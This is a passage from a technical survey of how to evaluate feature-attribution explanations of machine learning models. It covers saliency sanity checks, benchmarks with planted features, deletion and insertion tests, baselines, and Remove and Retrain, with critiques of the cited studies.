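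Their own results also show that a ranking is unstable only when features are both correlated and similarly important. In a breast cancer dataset, two measurements of cell size with a correlation of 0.98 swapped places in 48% of comparisons between models. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82, swapped in only 2% because one feature clearly mattered more. In data from Lending Club, a loan marketplace, none of the three correlated groups was unstable.

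### Averaging over retrained models

Caraker and colleagues propose giving up completeness. A modeller trains many models from different seeds, averages each feature's importance across them, and reports a tie between two features when their averages are too close to separate. In tests on artificial data, averaging over 25 models reduced the rate of swaps from 16–19% to 3–4%. They calculate that keeping swaps below 5% for a pair of features requires about 2.71σ²/Δ² models, where Δ is the average gap in importance between the two features and σ is how much that gap varies between models.

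For the most unstable pair in the breast cancer data, that formula gives about 120 models. Averages over 25 models still swapped the pair's order 30% of the time. Caraker and colleagues report no swaps for averages over 50, but they had trained only 50 models. Every average that uses each of those models once is identical, so the absence of swaps may not indicate what another 50 models would give.

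An average of attributions across retrained models describes the training procedure, not the model in use. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge this, yet recommend the average for adverse action notices. They simulated a lender with five correlated measures of income and 25 retrained models, and the top reason for 43% of refused applicants depended on the model. Averaging gave each applicant one stable reason. But the lender would use only one of those models to refuse an applicant, and Regulation B requires the notice to give the factors that the lender actually scored. If that model relied on salary while most of the others relied on bonuses, the averaged notice would be stable but give the wrong reason. A notice based on the deployed model's own attributions would differ from one that another model might have produced, but the other model played no part in the decision.

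The same distinction matters in audits for proxy discrimination, which check whether a model uses a feature such as postcode as a stand-in for race. Caraker and colleagues prove that if postcode is correlated with a legitimate feature such as income, and the two are about equally important, an audit of one trained model will rank postcode above income with a probability of about one half. Two auditors who each train their own copy of the model will therefore disagree about half the time, and Caraker and colleagues conclude that such audits are no better than coin flips.

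That conclusion holds for an auditor who wants to know whether the lender's way of building models tends to favour postcodes. One model is only a single sample of what that process produces, so averaging over retrained models is the right remedy. The conclusion does not hold for an auditor who wants to know whether the model now deciding on loans uses the postcode. The random seed may have determined how that model divides its weight between postcode and income, but the division still affects applicants' scores. Retraining does not help this auditor, who can instead submit pairs of applications that differ only in the postcode and compare the scores, although some pairs will combine a postcode with an income that is rare there.

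## Testing explanations on models whose behaviour is known

Even after deciding what an explanation should tell people, an evaluator needs a correct answer to compare it with, and nobody has one for an ordinary neural network. Researchers therefore construct cases in which they know part of the answer beforehand. They deliberately damage a model and check that its explanations change, plant a feature that a model has to use, or write the model by hand.

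### Randomising the weights or the labels

The simplest tests, from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), require only that two networks have learned different things. In the weight test, the evaluator computes a saliency map for an image, replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers, and computes the map again for the same image. If the map stays the same, it cannot reflect what the network learned. Adebayo and colleagues randomised the layers cumulatively, from the output layer down, until no learned weights remained. In a separate version, they randomised a single layer and left the rest unchanged.

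The label test compares saliency maps from two networks, one trained on the correct labels and the other on shuffled labels. The second network was trained until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels, and it did no better than chance on new images. If the two networks' maps match, the maps contain no information about how images relate to labels.

Adebayo and colleagues ran the weight test on Inception v3, a large photo classifier, and both tests on small networks that classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They measured the similarity of two maps in four ways. The first two use Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how closely the maps agree on the order of the pixels' importance. One uses signed attributions and the other uses absolute values, so that evidence for and against a class counts equally. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM),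 compares how the maps look, patch by patch. The fourth correlates the directions of the edges in the two maps.

The gradient and GradCAM passed both tests. GradCAM uses gradients at the network's last convolutional layer to draw a coarse heat map. Guided Backpropagation, which failed, computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU on the way back through the network. This gives cleaner pictures, but in the weight test they hardly changed, however many layers were randomised. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the GradCAM and Guided Backpropagation maps together, also failed. The failing methods' maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, an image filter that doesn't use the model.

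For Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the result depended on whether the measure kept the signs of the attributions. The rank correlation of signed attributions fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, but the correlation of absolute values stayed high, and a viewer could still make out the bird in the photograph after several rounds of randomisation. Both methods multiply by the input, which preserves its shape. In an image of a white digit on a black background, for example, every background pixel is zero and gets zero attribution whatever the weights are, so the digit always stands out. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) found the same effect of multiplying by the input in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*. Sundararajan and Taly had already objected in 2018 that the sign is part of an attribution,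 and that Integrated Gradients passes the test when the evaluator keeps it. Their objection is sound for users who see the signs, but a heat map that shows only strength hides the change in sign.

Passing these tests does not show that a method is faithful. A method that turned the network's weights into a picture by a fixed rule would pass easily, because it would produce a different picture for every network, but it would explain nothing. Failing the tests can still rule a method out for a purpose such as debugging.

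### Failures that come from the task

A saliency method can fail a test that compares its maps for a trained and a random network even when both maps are correct. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit. A correct map for the trained network highlights the digit, and a correct map for the random network may do the same, because the network has no other object to respond to. The maps then match because of the pictures, which is not evidence against the method.

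In causal terms, they argue, the task confounds the model's effect on the map because it determines both what the trained model learns and which images the evaluator uses. To remove this confounding, they recommend running the test on several tasks, including artificial ones in which a trained network and a random one should attend to different places. In one of their artificial tasks, a network had to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. In another, each image placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. On these tasks, Guided Backpropagation's maps differed clearly between trained and random networks, and for the paired photographs the maps highlighted the espresso.

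This refutes the strong claim that Guided Backpropagation is independent of the model. However, the evidence is a set of example maps that Yona and Greenfeld judged by eye, a practice the original tests were meant to replace. The result also doesn't help someone who uses the method on ordinary photographs of single objects, where its maps still look the same for a trained network and a random one. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too weak to separate the existing methods, since the gradient and Guided Backpropagation both pass the revised version. Kokhlikyan and colleagues repeated the tests on text classifiers and found that the conclusions for images did not carry over directly.

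### Noise, and layers that stay intact

Researchers sometimes go beyond pass and fail and rank methods by how much their maps change. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, give two reasons not to. The first is in the formula for SSIM. For a patch of map A and the same patch of map B, it is

SSIM = (2μ_A μ_B + C₁)/(μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) × (2σ_AB + C₂)/(σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

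Here μ is a patch's mean, σ² its variance, σ_AB the covariance of the two patches, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants. If the maps are unrelated noise, σ_AB is zero and the second fraction shrinks towards zero. A method that returned fresh random noise each time would therefore get nearly the best possible score. Gradients in deep ReLU networks behave much like noise, so part of their good result may come from this rather than from sensitivity to the model.

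The second reason is that randomising from the top leaves the lower layers working. Write the network as g(φ(x)), where φ is the intact lower part and g the randomised upper part. If φ does not respond to a pixel, the network's output cannot either, so a faithful method must give that pixel a low score both before and after randomisation. Strong signals also tend to survive. Binder and colleagues consider a unit that applies random weights to two equally large sets of activations, one at least ten times as strong as the other. They prove that the chance of the weak set outweighing a positive contribution from the strong set is at most about 3%. Skip connections, which copy a layer's input past the layer, preserve even more. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of ResNet-34, which has such connections, its scores for 1,000 classes still correlated strongly with the original scores,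 so a faithful map should also change little.

They started from a conflict between two kinds of test. Guided Backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer, did badly under randomisation. But both beat the gradient and Integrated Gradients when the evaluator blurred the patches that each map ranked highest and measured the fall in the output. Several of them helped to invent LRP and so had a stake in the outcome, but anyone can check the algebra. They accept that explanations should respond to a model's weights, and recommend using randomisation only as a yes-or-no test. They also suggest that randomising from the bottom up might work better, because it destroys the strong low-level signals first.

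*Sanity Checks Revisited* (Hedström, 2023) proposes two repairs. One averages over samples to reduce the influence of noise. The other randomises all the weights at once, leaving no layer intact, and checks whether the explanation has become more complex, which requires no similarity measure. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) develops the same two repairs. Researchers who keep SSIM must also decide how much change is enough. *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods* (2023) counts a method as sensitive to a layer if SSIM falls below 0.99, which can happen when the map has barely changed. The choice of measure still affects results. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the original procedure to a new image classifier, and after the final layer was randomised, the maps were more similar by Pearson correlation than by rank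 correlation.

### The truth about the data and the truth about the model

To learn whether an explanation is correct, and not merely responsive, an evaluator needs to know which features the model uses. Agarwal and colleagues explain that inventing a dataset and choosing which features determine its labels doesn't always provide this knowledge. Suppose the labels depend only on features A and B, but A is correlated with C and B with D. A model trained on this dataset may learn to use C and D and still be very accurate. An evaluator who scores explanations against A and B would then reject a correct explanation that names C and D, and accept an incorrect one that names A and B.

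Their remedy is SynthGauss, a generator of artificial data that leaves the model no stand-ins to learn. It works as follows:

1. Place the centres of several clusters far apart. By default there are 10 clusters and 20 features, and the centre of cluster k has the value 6 for feature k and 0 for the others.
2. Scatter points around each centre so that, within a cluster, every feature varies independently of the rest.
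3. For each cluster, draw a mask m of zeros and ones, in which each feature has a 25% chance of a one, and a list of weights w between −1 and 1.
4. Compute each point's label from its features, using the weights that the mask lets through.

The mask is the right answer for every point in its cluster. On average it names 5 of the 20 features.

Agarwal and colleagues' theorem covers only the most accurate model possible, although they write that any accurate model trained on such data will use the features in the masks. They suppose that the best model relies on a wrong feature, then assert that a model with the right features would be more accurate, which is a contradiction. This argument does not apply to less accurate models. Their neural network classifies 90.32% of test points correctly and their logistic regression 81.76%, so the theorem cannot cover both. The logistic regression could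 not follow the masks in any case, because it has one set of weights for all ten clusters.

The masks also cover only local changes to the input. Feature 3 is close to 6 in cluster 3 and close to 0 in the other clusters. An accurate model needs it to recognise which cluster a point belongs to, yet the mask for cluster 3 leaves it out three times in four. Leaving it out is right for small changes within the cluster. But Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros compares the point with one far outside the cluster, so it may correctly give feature 3 a large attribution that counts as an error under the mask.

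When a model is written by hand, we know exactly what it computes. *XAI-Units* (2025) provides small networks with known formulas, along with matching data, and derives the correct attributions from the formulas. These attributions are defined relative to a baseline, so the plain gradient can fail the test even when it gives the model's slopes exactly. *AttributionLab* (2023) also uses fully synthetic settings, and acknowledges that they may look primitive compared with real datasets and the networks trained on them.

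### Planting a feature the model has to use

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, modify real images and text so that a model can be accurate only by relying on features they planted. Earlier tests of this kind lacked that guarantee. In one, every dog appeared against one sort of background and every bird against another, and the researchers assumed that a correct explanation would credit the background. Zhou and colleagues trained a network on the same data and found that it could classify images accurately from either the animal or the background alone. They make a similar objection to Yang (2019), *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, which reports that some methods tend to credit unimportant features. In that benchmark, a foreground object is supposed to receive credit when it correlates with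 the label, but the model could ignore the object and classify the image from its background.

Their solution is to corrupt the original labels first. In a task with two classes, they keep each label with probability r and flip it otherwise. At r = 0.5 the new labels are random, so nothing in the original image predicts them. They then alter the images according to the new labels, for example by adding a watermark to every positive one. A network's expected accuracy can exceed 50% only if it uses the watermark, so a network that reaches 95% must depend on it. The correct map covers every place where a watermark could appear, because a network can also use the absence of a watermark to classify an image.

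One test used photographs of easily confused bird species, with five kinds of alteration: a watermark, blurring, noise, and shifts in brightness or hue. Of 100 networks, 70 exceeded 95% accuracy. For these, almost all the attribution should have fallen inside the altered region. None of the five methods tested (the gradient, SmoothGrad, GradCAM, LIME and SHAP) consistently did so. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% of its attribution inside regions that covered 40% of the image, where a random map would have placed 40%.

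That result is less bad than it sounds, because if those averages held for a single image, each pixel in the altered region would get about 3.3 times as much attribution as a pixel outside it, and a viewer might well notice. But the results varied widely between alterations. Methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence, so someone looking at a negative prediction could misunderstand its cause. As the networks came to depend more on the planted feature during training, only SHAP's attributions to watermarks rose steadily with accuracy. Making an alteration more visible also helped SHAP with watermarks, but did not consistently help the other methods.

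Zhou and colleagues also varied r, the proportion of cases in which the original image predicts the label. At r = 0.8, a network may reasonably use both the bird and the planted feature. They calculated that if the network is perfect, the Shapley rule should give the planted feature at least 1.5 − r of the credit, which is 70% in this case. SHAP, which is supposed to approximate Shapley values, followed this trend for watermarks but not for the other alterations.

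For text, they randomly labelled beer reviews as positive or negative, then changed every article to "the" in the positive reviews and to "a" in the negative ones, so that only the articles predicted the label. They then trained a network that weights words by attention. It was over 97% accurate, but the articles, which made up 7.9% of the words, received only 8.6% of the attention. Some researchers read attention weights as attributions, and this result is good evidence against reading them as a list of important words. It doesn't show that the attention mechanism ignored the articles, because the network mixes information from neighbouring words before it applies attention. Attention to "beer" may therefore include information about the "the" in front of it.

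### Finding a flaw that nobody has named

In all these tests the evaluator knows what to look for, but an engineer inspecting a hospital's model usually doesn't. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether explanations would alert such a person to a spurious feature, one that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection to the task.

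The experiments used X-rays of hands, from which a network estimates the patient's age group, as well as X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs. In each dataset, the researchers planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in the training images of one class. To confirm that a network relied on the planted feature, they added it to images that the network had put in other classes and measured the percentage that moved to the class trained with that feature. A network counted as spurious if more than 85% moved, and as normal if less than 10% moved for every class and all three features.

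They then used SSIM to compare each map of a tagged image with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. A useful method's maps should match the ideal map for the spurious network, which uses the tag, but not for the normal network.

| Method | Hand X-rays, spurious network | Hand X-rays, normal network | Dogs, spurious network | Dogs, normal network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
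| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The normal networks score nearly as high as the spurious ones, so high scores on the spurious networks are not enough to show that the methods work. Guided Backpropagation scores highest on the spurious networks, even though it failed the randomisation tests. On dogs, the gradient's maps resemble the tag-only map more closely for the network that ignores the tag than for the one that relies on it. An engineer who saw the tag highlighted would often wrongly suspect a sound model of relying on it. SSIM may inflate all of these scores, since it also counts matching blank areas as similarity, but that would not explain why the two kinds of network are so hard to tell apart.

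An engineer with no tagged images can look for the problem only in the network's maps of ordinary images. Adebayo and colleagues compared these maps between spurious and normal networks. On hand X-rays, the similarity was 0.75 for Guided Backpropagation and between 0.35 and 0.39 for the other methods. They conclude that none of the methods would reveal the problem. By their own rule of thumb, though, a score between 0.2 and 0.4 is weak similarity, so most of the maps did differ. They don't report the similarity between maps from two separately trained normal networks, which would show how much difference to expect without a spurious feature. In any case, the difference would help only someone with a normal network for comparison. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to score explanations when the spurious feature is unknown, and offers a more optimistic assessment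 of whether some of them can detect it.

A study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, tested how people use the explanations. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for deployment. Some saw SmoothGrad maps, some saw a list of influential training images, and some saw scores from TCAV, which measures how much a concept chosen by the user, such as stripes, affects the output. A control group saw only predictions. Among participants not warned about spurious features, the median rating for a model that relied on them was 3 with any of the explanations and 4 without. The explanations thus made people somewhat more doubtful but did not lead them to reject the model. With a warning, the median fell to 2 for TCAV and stayed at 3 for the other two. TCAV works only if the user already thinks to test the right concept,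 so its success depended on the warning.

### Attributions when there is nothing to learn

Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, used random labels to test attribution methods for biases of their own. They randomly labelled sequences of 20 tokens, such as random strings of full stops and commas, and trained two language models, BERT and the newer ModernBERT, to predict the labels. The models performed at chance on test data. Since no token or position predicts the label, the researchers reasoned that a method's top-ranked token should fall equally often on each of the 20 positions. They measured departures from this even spread on a scale from 0 to 1, using ten training runs for each model and six attribution settings.

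On the strings of full stops and commas, the position of the gradient's top token was far from evenly spread, with a position bias of 0.53 for BERT and 0.66 for ModernBERT. The corresponding figures for LIME were 0.23 and 0.07. Averaged over all six settings, ModernBERT had the same position bias as BERT on this dataset and less on the other two, but more bias towards particular tokens on all three. Two common faithfulness scores, one based on deleting tokens and the other on keeping only the top token, were close to zero for every method, so the gradient did not stand out on either.

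A second experiment used real sentences and models with F1 scores above 0.98 at detecting statements about cause and effect. Each input consisted of three sentences, and the dataset included every set of three in all six orders. If position made no difference, the top-ranked word would be in each of the three positions a third of the time. For BERT, it was in the last sentence slightly more often than that, especially when none of the sentences was causal. The spread was more even for ModernBERT overall, although on causal texts a version of SHAP had a bias of 0.11, compared with 0.01 for LIME.

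Kamp and colleagues conclude that the bias probably comes from the attribution methods and not the models, because they had controlled the data. This repeats the mistake about A, B, C and D. Random labels guarantee that the first token is useless for prediction, but not that the model's output does not depend on it. A network that has failed to learn a task still produces an output, which may depend heavily on the first token. If it does, the gradient correctly shows that dependence. One of their own results suggests this. On strings in which every punctuation mark appears once, the gradient's position bias was 0.44 for BERT and 0.05 for ModernBERT, and the method alone cannot produce that difference.

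The study argues that if the model were the only source of the bias, all the methods would show the same bias. It found that the method furthest from the others was usually also furthest from an even spread. But two methods can disagree without either being wrong, as the gradient and gradient times input did on the credit score. Changing the token at each position in turn and measuring how much the output changes would show whether the model itself favours the first position. Until someone does this, the study is better evidence that attributions follow patterns unrelated to the task than that they misrepresent the model.

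### Whether the results carry over to ordinary models

Zhou and colleagues' networks depended almost entirely on a single feature, which makes them easier to explain than an ordinary network that combines many faint ones. A method that cannot find that one feature is unlikely to do better when there are hundreds. Failure on a constructed model is therefore a serious warning, provided that the evaluator has checked what the model really does and has not set a task, like the handwritten digits, on which even a faithful method would fail.

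Successes generalise less well. In tests on one set of bird photographs and one network architecture, SHAP tracked watermarks but not other alterations. If a result doesn't transfer from a watermark to a change of hue, there is little reason to expect it to transfer from bird photographs to loan applications. Kamp and colleagues also warn against extending their findings to other attribution methods or other artificial data.

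Zhou and colleagues recommend a dry run, in which developers train models that must use a known feature and try out their explanation method on these before turning to the real model. It narrows the gap because the architecture, the data and the method's settings can match those of the real case. Adding Adebayo and colleagues' normal networks makes it possible to count false alarms as well. For a lender worried about postcodes, the combined procedure would be:

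1. Copy the training data, replace the labels with coin tosses, and change the postcodes so that they predict the new labels.
2. Train several models of the same type as the real one, keep the accurate ones, and confirm that changing the postcode changes their output.
3. Train several more models on the original data without the postcode's values in any meaningful order, and confirm that changing the postcode does not affect their output.
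4. Run the explanation method on both sets and record how often it ranks the postcode highly in each.

If the method flags the postcode in 90% of the first set and 60% of the second, a high rank for the postcode in the real model is weak evidence that the model depends on it. These rates apply to a model that depends completely on the postcode, so the lender should repeat the procedure with weaker links, as Zhou and colleagues did by raising r.

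Tests with planted features cover only the features that researchers think to plant. Watermarks and blurred backgrounds are also cruder than many of the shortcuts that networks learn on their own. Zhou and colleagues suggest using generative models to plant more realistic features, such as an object painted into a scene or a word that fits its sentence.

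## Removing features and measuring the change in output

A lender can try out explanation methods on models with planted features, but it also has to test explanations of the model it actually uses, where no correct answer is available for comparison. An evaluator can still remove the features that an explanation names and see whether the output changes. The result also depends on what replaces the removed features and how the model handles incomplete inputs, so this is not a direct test of faithfulness.

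### Deletion and insertion

The deletion test works as follows:

1. Rank the input's features from the highest attribution to the lowest.
2. Replace the top feature with a baseline value, such as zero or the feature's average, and record the model's output.
3. Replace the next feature as well, and continue until nothing of the original input remains.
4. Plot the output against the share of features removed, and measure the area under the curve.

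If the ranking is right, the output falls early and the area is small. Insertion instead starts from an input of only baseline values and restores features from the top of the ranking down, so a large area indicates a better ranking.

A 224 by 224 image has about 50,000 pixels, so evaluators usually remove them in batches. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) uses 100 steps, replaces removed pixels with the dataset's average colour, and tracks the probability of one class. The area under the resulting curve means little on its own, because removing pixels in any order eventually destroys the image. Sarpong and Commey therefore compare both curves with those from a random order.

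*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) scores attributions by subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area, and also produces attributions by optimising these areas directly. A high score on the same curves is not independent evidence that the optimised attributions are faithful, because their rankings were chosen to score well.

### Sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity

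Many explanations of text simply name a set of words, R. Shanklin and colleagues give the two standard measures for these, where s is the model's score for the class it predicted:

sufficiency = s(x) − s(only the words in R)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without the words in R)

Low sufficiency and high comprehensiveness scores are good, because they mean that the prediction holds when the model sees only the named words, R, and weakens when those words are removed. For an attribution, R is usually the k words with the highest attribution values.

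The model with four yes-or-no features showed that these measures can disagree. To see why, suppose a model rates how positive a film review is, and the review reads "superb, never dull".

| Words the model receives | Score |
|---|---|
| superb, never dull | 0.9 |
| superb | 0.9 |
| never dull | 0.8 |
| never | 0.5 |
| superb, dull | 0.6 |

The explanation "superb" has a sufficiency of 0 and a comprehensiveness of 0.1, while "never" has a sufficiency of 0.4 and a comprehensiveness of 0.3. "Superb" is therefore better by sufficiency, where lower is better, and "never" is better by comprehensiveness, where higher is better. Both results are reasonable. "Superb" is enough for a high score, but removing it barely lowers the score because "never dull" is nearly as positive. Removing "never" lowers the score more because it turns praise into criticism, although the word has little effect alone.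 Someone checking whether the model handles negation needs the explanation "never".

Infidelity tests the numbers in an attribution as well as their order. The evaluator draws a change I at random, subtracts it from the input, and compares the actual fall in the score with the fall that the attribution φ predicts:

infidelity = E[ (φᵀI − (s(x) − s(x − I)))² ]

The formula multiplies each attribution by the size of the change, so it treats attributions as slopes. For the applicant at (1, 4) in the two-feature credit score, setting the years in the job to zero means I = (0, 4), and the score falls by 4. The gradient, (3, 1), correctly predicts a fall of 1 × 4 = 4. Gradient times input, (3, 4), predicts 4 × 4 = 16, even though its attribution of 4 is the correct contribution of the job compared with zero. If the evaluator instead uses I to mark removed features with ones, gradient times input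 predicts the correct fall of 4, but the gradient predicts a fall of 1.

### The baseline favours methods that share it

The credit score also shows how the replacement value can determine the result of a deletion test. The applicant scores 7, and the population averages are (0, 3.5).

| Order of removal | Score when zeros replace the features | Score when averages replace the features |
|---|---|---|
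| Income, then job | 7, 4, 0 | 7, 4, 3.5 |
| Job, then income | 7, 3, 0 | 7, 6.5, 3.5 |

If the evaluator replaces removed features with zeros, removing the job first gives the lower curve, which favours gradient times input because it ranks the job first. With averages, removing income first gives the lower curve, which favours SHAP because it ranks income first and measures contributions from the average. Integrated Gradients scores best on either test if the user gives it the matching baseline. The choice of replacement value therefore determines which method scores best, and the deletion scores show only which methods used the same reference point as the test.

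Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, extend this to every linear model. Removing feature i by setting it to zero lowers the output by wᵢxᵢ, its weight times its value. The first feature removed stays missing at every later step, so its contribution is counted in the area more times than any other. The best order therefore runs from the largest wᵢxᵢ to the smallest. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients produce that order. So do occlusion, which removes one feature at a time and records the change, and RISE, which averages the output over many random masks.

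Picard and colleagues then consider a baseline that adds random noise to a feature instead of erasing it. They conclude that the gradient and SmoothGrad are now the best methods, because the effect of the noise depends only on the weight. But the proof contains a sign error. The noise they specify lies between 0 and 1, so it raises a feature by ½ on average. Disturbing the applicant's income first gives average scores of 8.5 and then 9, while disturbing the job first gives 7.5 and then 9. A lower curve counts as better, and the lower curve here comes from starting with the smaller weight, so the gradient's ranking is the worst one. The gradient would win if the noise lowered the features on average, or if the evaluator measured the size of the change and ignored its direction. The main conclusion still holds that the best method depends on the baseline, even for a linear model, because adding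 noise tests the weights alone while zeros test weights times values.

For deep networks they had to rely on experiments. They ran deletion and insertion with 11 baselines on 14,000 explanations of ResNet50, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The baselines added noise, filled the removed area with a single value, blurred or shuffled parts of the image, or kept some of its spatial frequencies. The methods' ranking under deletion changed greatly from one baseline to another. Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score, which other researchers had proposed as a fix, did not stabilise the ranking either.

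Insertion alone gave much steadier rankings on ResNet50 and slightly less steady ones on a vision transformer. The steadiness on ResNet50 is a weak reason to prefer insertion alone, because of which images produce the score.

### Scores from images the network has never seen

Picard and colleagues measured how strange the altered images were by comparing each one with the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from off-distribution images, while most of the deletion score came from images that still resembled the training data. Insertion starts from a picture with no trace of the original, so it gives the highest scores to attributions that most quickly restore something the network can recognise. All the baselines share that unfamiliar starting point, and Picard and colleagues argue that this is why insertion's rankings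 agree. If so, the agreement results from how the network handles strange images and is little evidence of which explanations are faithful.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) gave earlier evidence of the size of this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, which cut a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The damaged photographs therefore still contained most of the information needed to classify them, and the first network failed largely because it had never seen such pictures. A deletion curve cannot show how much of a falling score is due to lost information and how much to unfamiliar images.

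A baseline should remove information without making the input strange, but in Picard and colleagues' tests the baselines that removed more also produced stranger images. With many baselines, the network confidently assigned a class to an image consisting only of the baseline, rather than treating it as empty. Filling the gaps with a generative model makes realistic images but may restore the information that was removed. In their example, a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them. Deletion removes the snow, but the generative model fills the gap with more snow because the image contains a husky.

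Their own baseline is an image designed for each network to bring every activation in the penultimate layer as close to zero as possible, so that the final layer receives no evidence for any class. To keep the image fairly natural, they fix the strength of each spatial frequency at the dataset's average and adjust only the phases, which determine where the patterns fall. This baseline balanced removing information and staying near the training data better than the others did.

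The comparison favors the new baseline, however, because Picard and colleagues measure removal by the size of the network's final outputs, and setting the preceding layer to zero makes those outputs small almost by construction. They also acknowledge that the search may not find the best picture. Each network needs its own baseline, so comparing explanations across two networks would mean using two different tests. The evidence shows that the new baseline is less disruptive, which is useful, but not that the resulting ranking of methods is correct.

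### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues' solution was to let the network get used to the damage. Their test, Remove and Retrain (ROAR), has four steps:

1. Compute an attribution for every training and test image.
2. Replace the top 10% of pixels in each image with the average colour, and make further copies of the dataset with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% replaced.
3. Train new networks from scratch on each copy, five times to average out chance.
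4. Measure their accuracy on test images with the same damage. A lower accuracy counts as a better attribution.

They applied it to 18 ways of computing attributions on three collections of photographs, which required 540 modified datasets. The gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than choosing pixels at random. Ordinary SmoothGrad did worse than a single estimate, despite needing more computation. Only two variants did far better than chance: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance.

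Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that ROAR measures the accuracy of a retrained network, not the one that the attributions explain. In the earlier example, the lender's model never uses the postcode figure that exactly tracks an applicant's income. A faithful attribution identifies income. When ROAR removes income, the retrained model uses the postcode figure instead, and accuracy stays the same. ROAR would score this attribution poorly, even though the attribution was right about the lender's model. Hooker and colleagues suggest watching for a sudden fall in accuracy once all the redundant features have been removed, but a photograph may have too many overlapping clues for that fall to be visible.

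Hooker and colleagues' demonstration of ROAR has a related problem. They generated data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label, and fitted a linear model. They then removed the 12 uninformative features first, as the worst possible ranking would. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but when the model was retrained, as in ROAR, accuracy held until the informative features started to be removed. They concluded that the test without retraining is misleading. But all 16 features contained the same shared noise, and a linear model can use the features they call uninformative to subtract that noise from the informative ones. The original model therefore depended on both kinds of feature, which the test without retraining detected and ROAR missed.

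ROAR is better understood as a test of which features in the data are useful for prediction. This can help, for example, when deciding which questions to drop from an application form. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) applies it to 30,000 credit card clients described by 23 features. It averages the attributions over all the clients and removes the same features from everybody, so the result doesn't measure whether any one client's explanation is faithful. Accuracy started at 77.4%, and after retraining it cannot fall much below that of a model that always predicts the more common outcome. If most clients repay, accuracy may fall only slightly even when the features are ranked perfectly.

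### Clues that the removal leaves behind

A retrained network can also learn from which pixels were erased. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of deciding whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good attribution marks the object, and ROAR erases it. The retrained network still answers correctly by using the position of the erased patch, so the good attribution fails the test.

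They express the problem in terms of mutual information, I, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. Let x′ be the damaged image, C its class and M the mask, meaning the pattern of removed pixels:

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

The left side determines how accurate the retrained network can be. The evaluator wants to measure only the first term on the right, the information in the remaining pixel values. The second term is the information in the shape of the mask. The last term cancels the second only if the network cannot work out the mask from the image. When a single colour fills every hole, the mask is visible, so the second term is not cancelled. To find out how much masks reveal, Rong and colleagues trained networks on the masks alone for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Some reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for networks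 that saw the full images.

Negative attributions can give the retrained network a different kind of clue, as Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) describe in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*. Suppose pointed ears are strong evidence for a fox and weaker evidence for a cat. In pictures of foxes, the ears get a high attribution, so ROAR erases them. In pictures of cats, the ears may get a negative attribution because they make "fox" more likely, so ROAR leaves them in. Only cats then have pointed ears in the damaged dataset, which makes the retrained network's task easier than before, and ROAR gives the attribution a worse score as a result. Cai and colleagues prove that a shared feature becomes more informative in this way, and suggest ranking features by the size of their attributions, ignoring the sign. This may help explain the original ROAR results, since SmoothGrad-Squared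 and VarGrad both discard signs.

The shape of the removed region affects the result even when it has nothing to do with the model. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) removed half of each bird photograph and retrained. Accuracy was 71% when the missing pixels were scattered at random, but 28% when they formed one randomly placed rectangle. A random rectangle would therefore look like an excellent explanation compared with the usual control of randomly scattered pixels.

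Song and colleagues then blurred the maps of real attribution methods. Blurring uses neither the model nor the photograph, so it cannot add information about the model to a map. It still improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, though some differences were small. Song and colleagues conclude that a better ROAR score is not by itself evidence that a map contains more information about the model.

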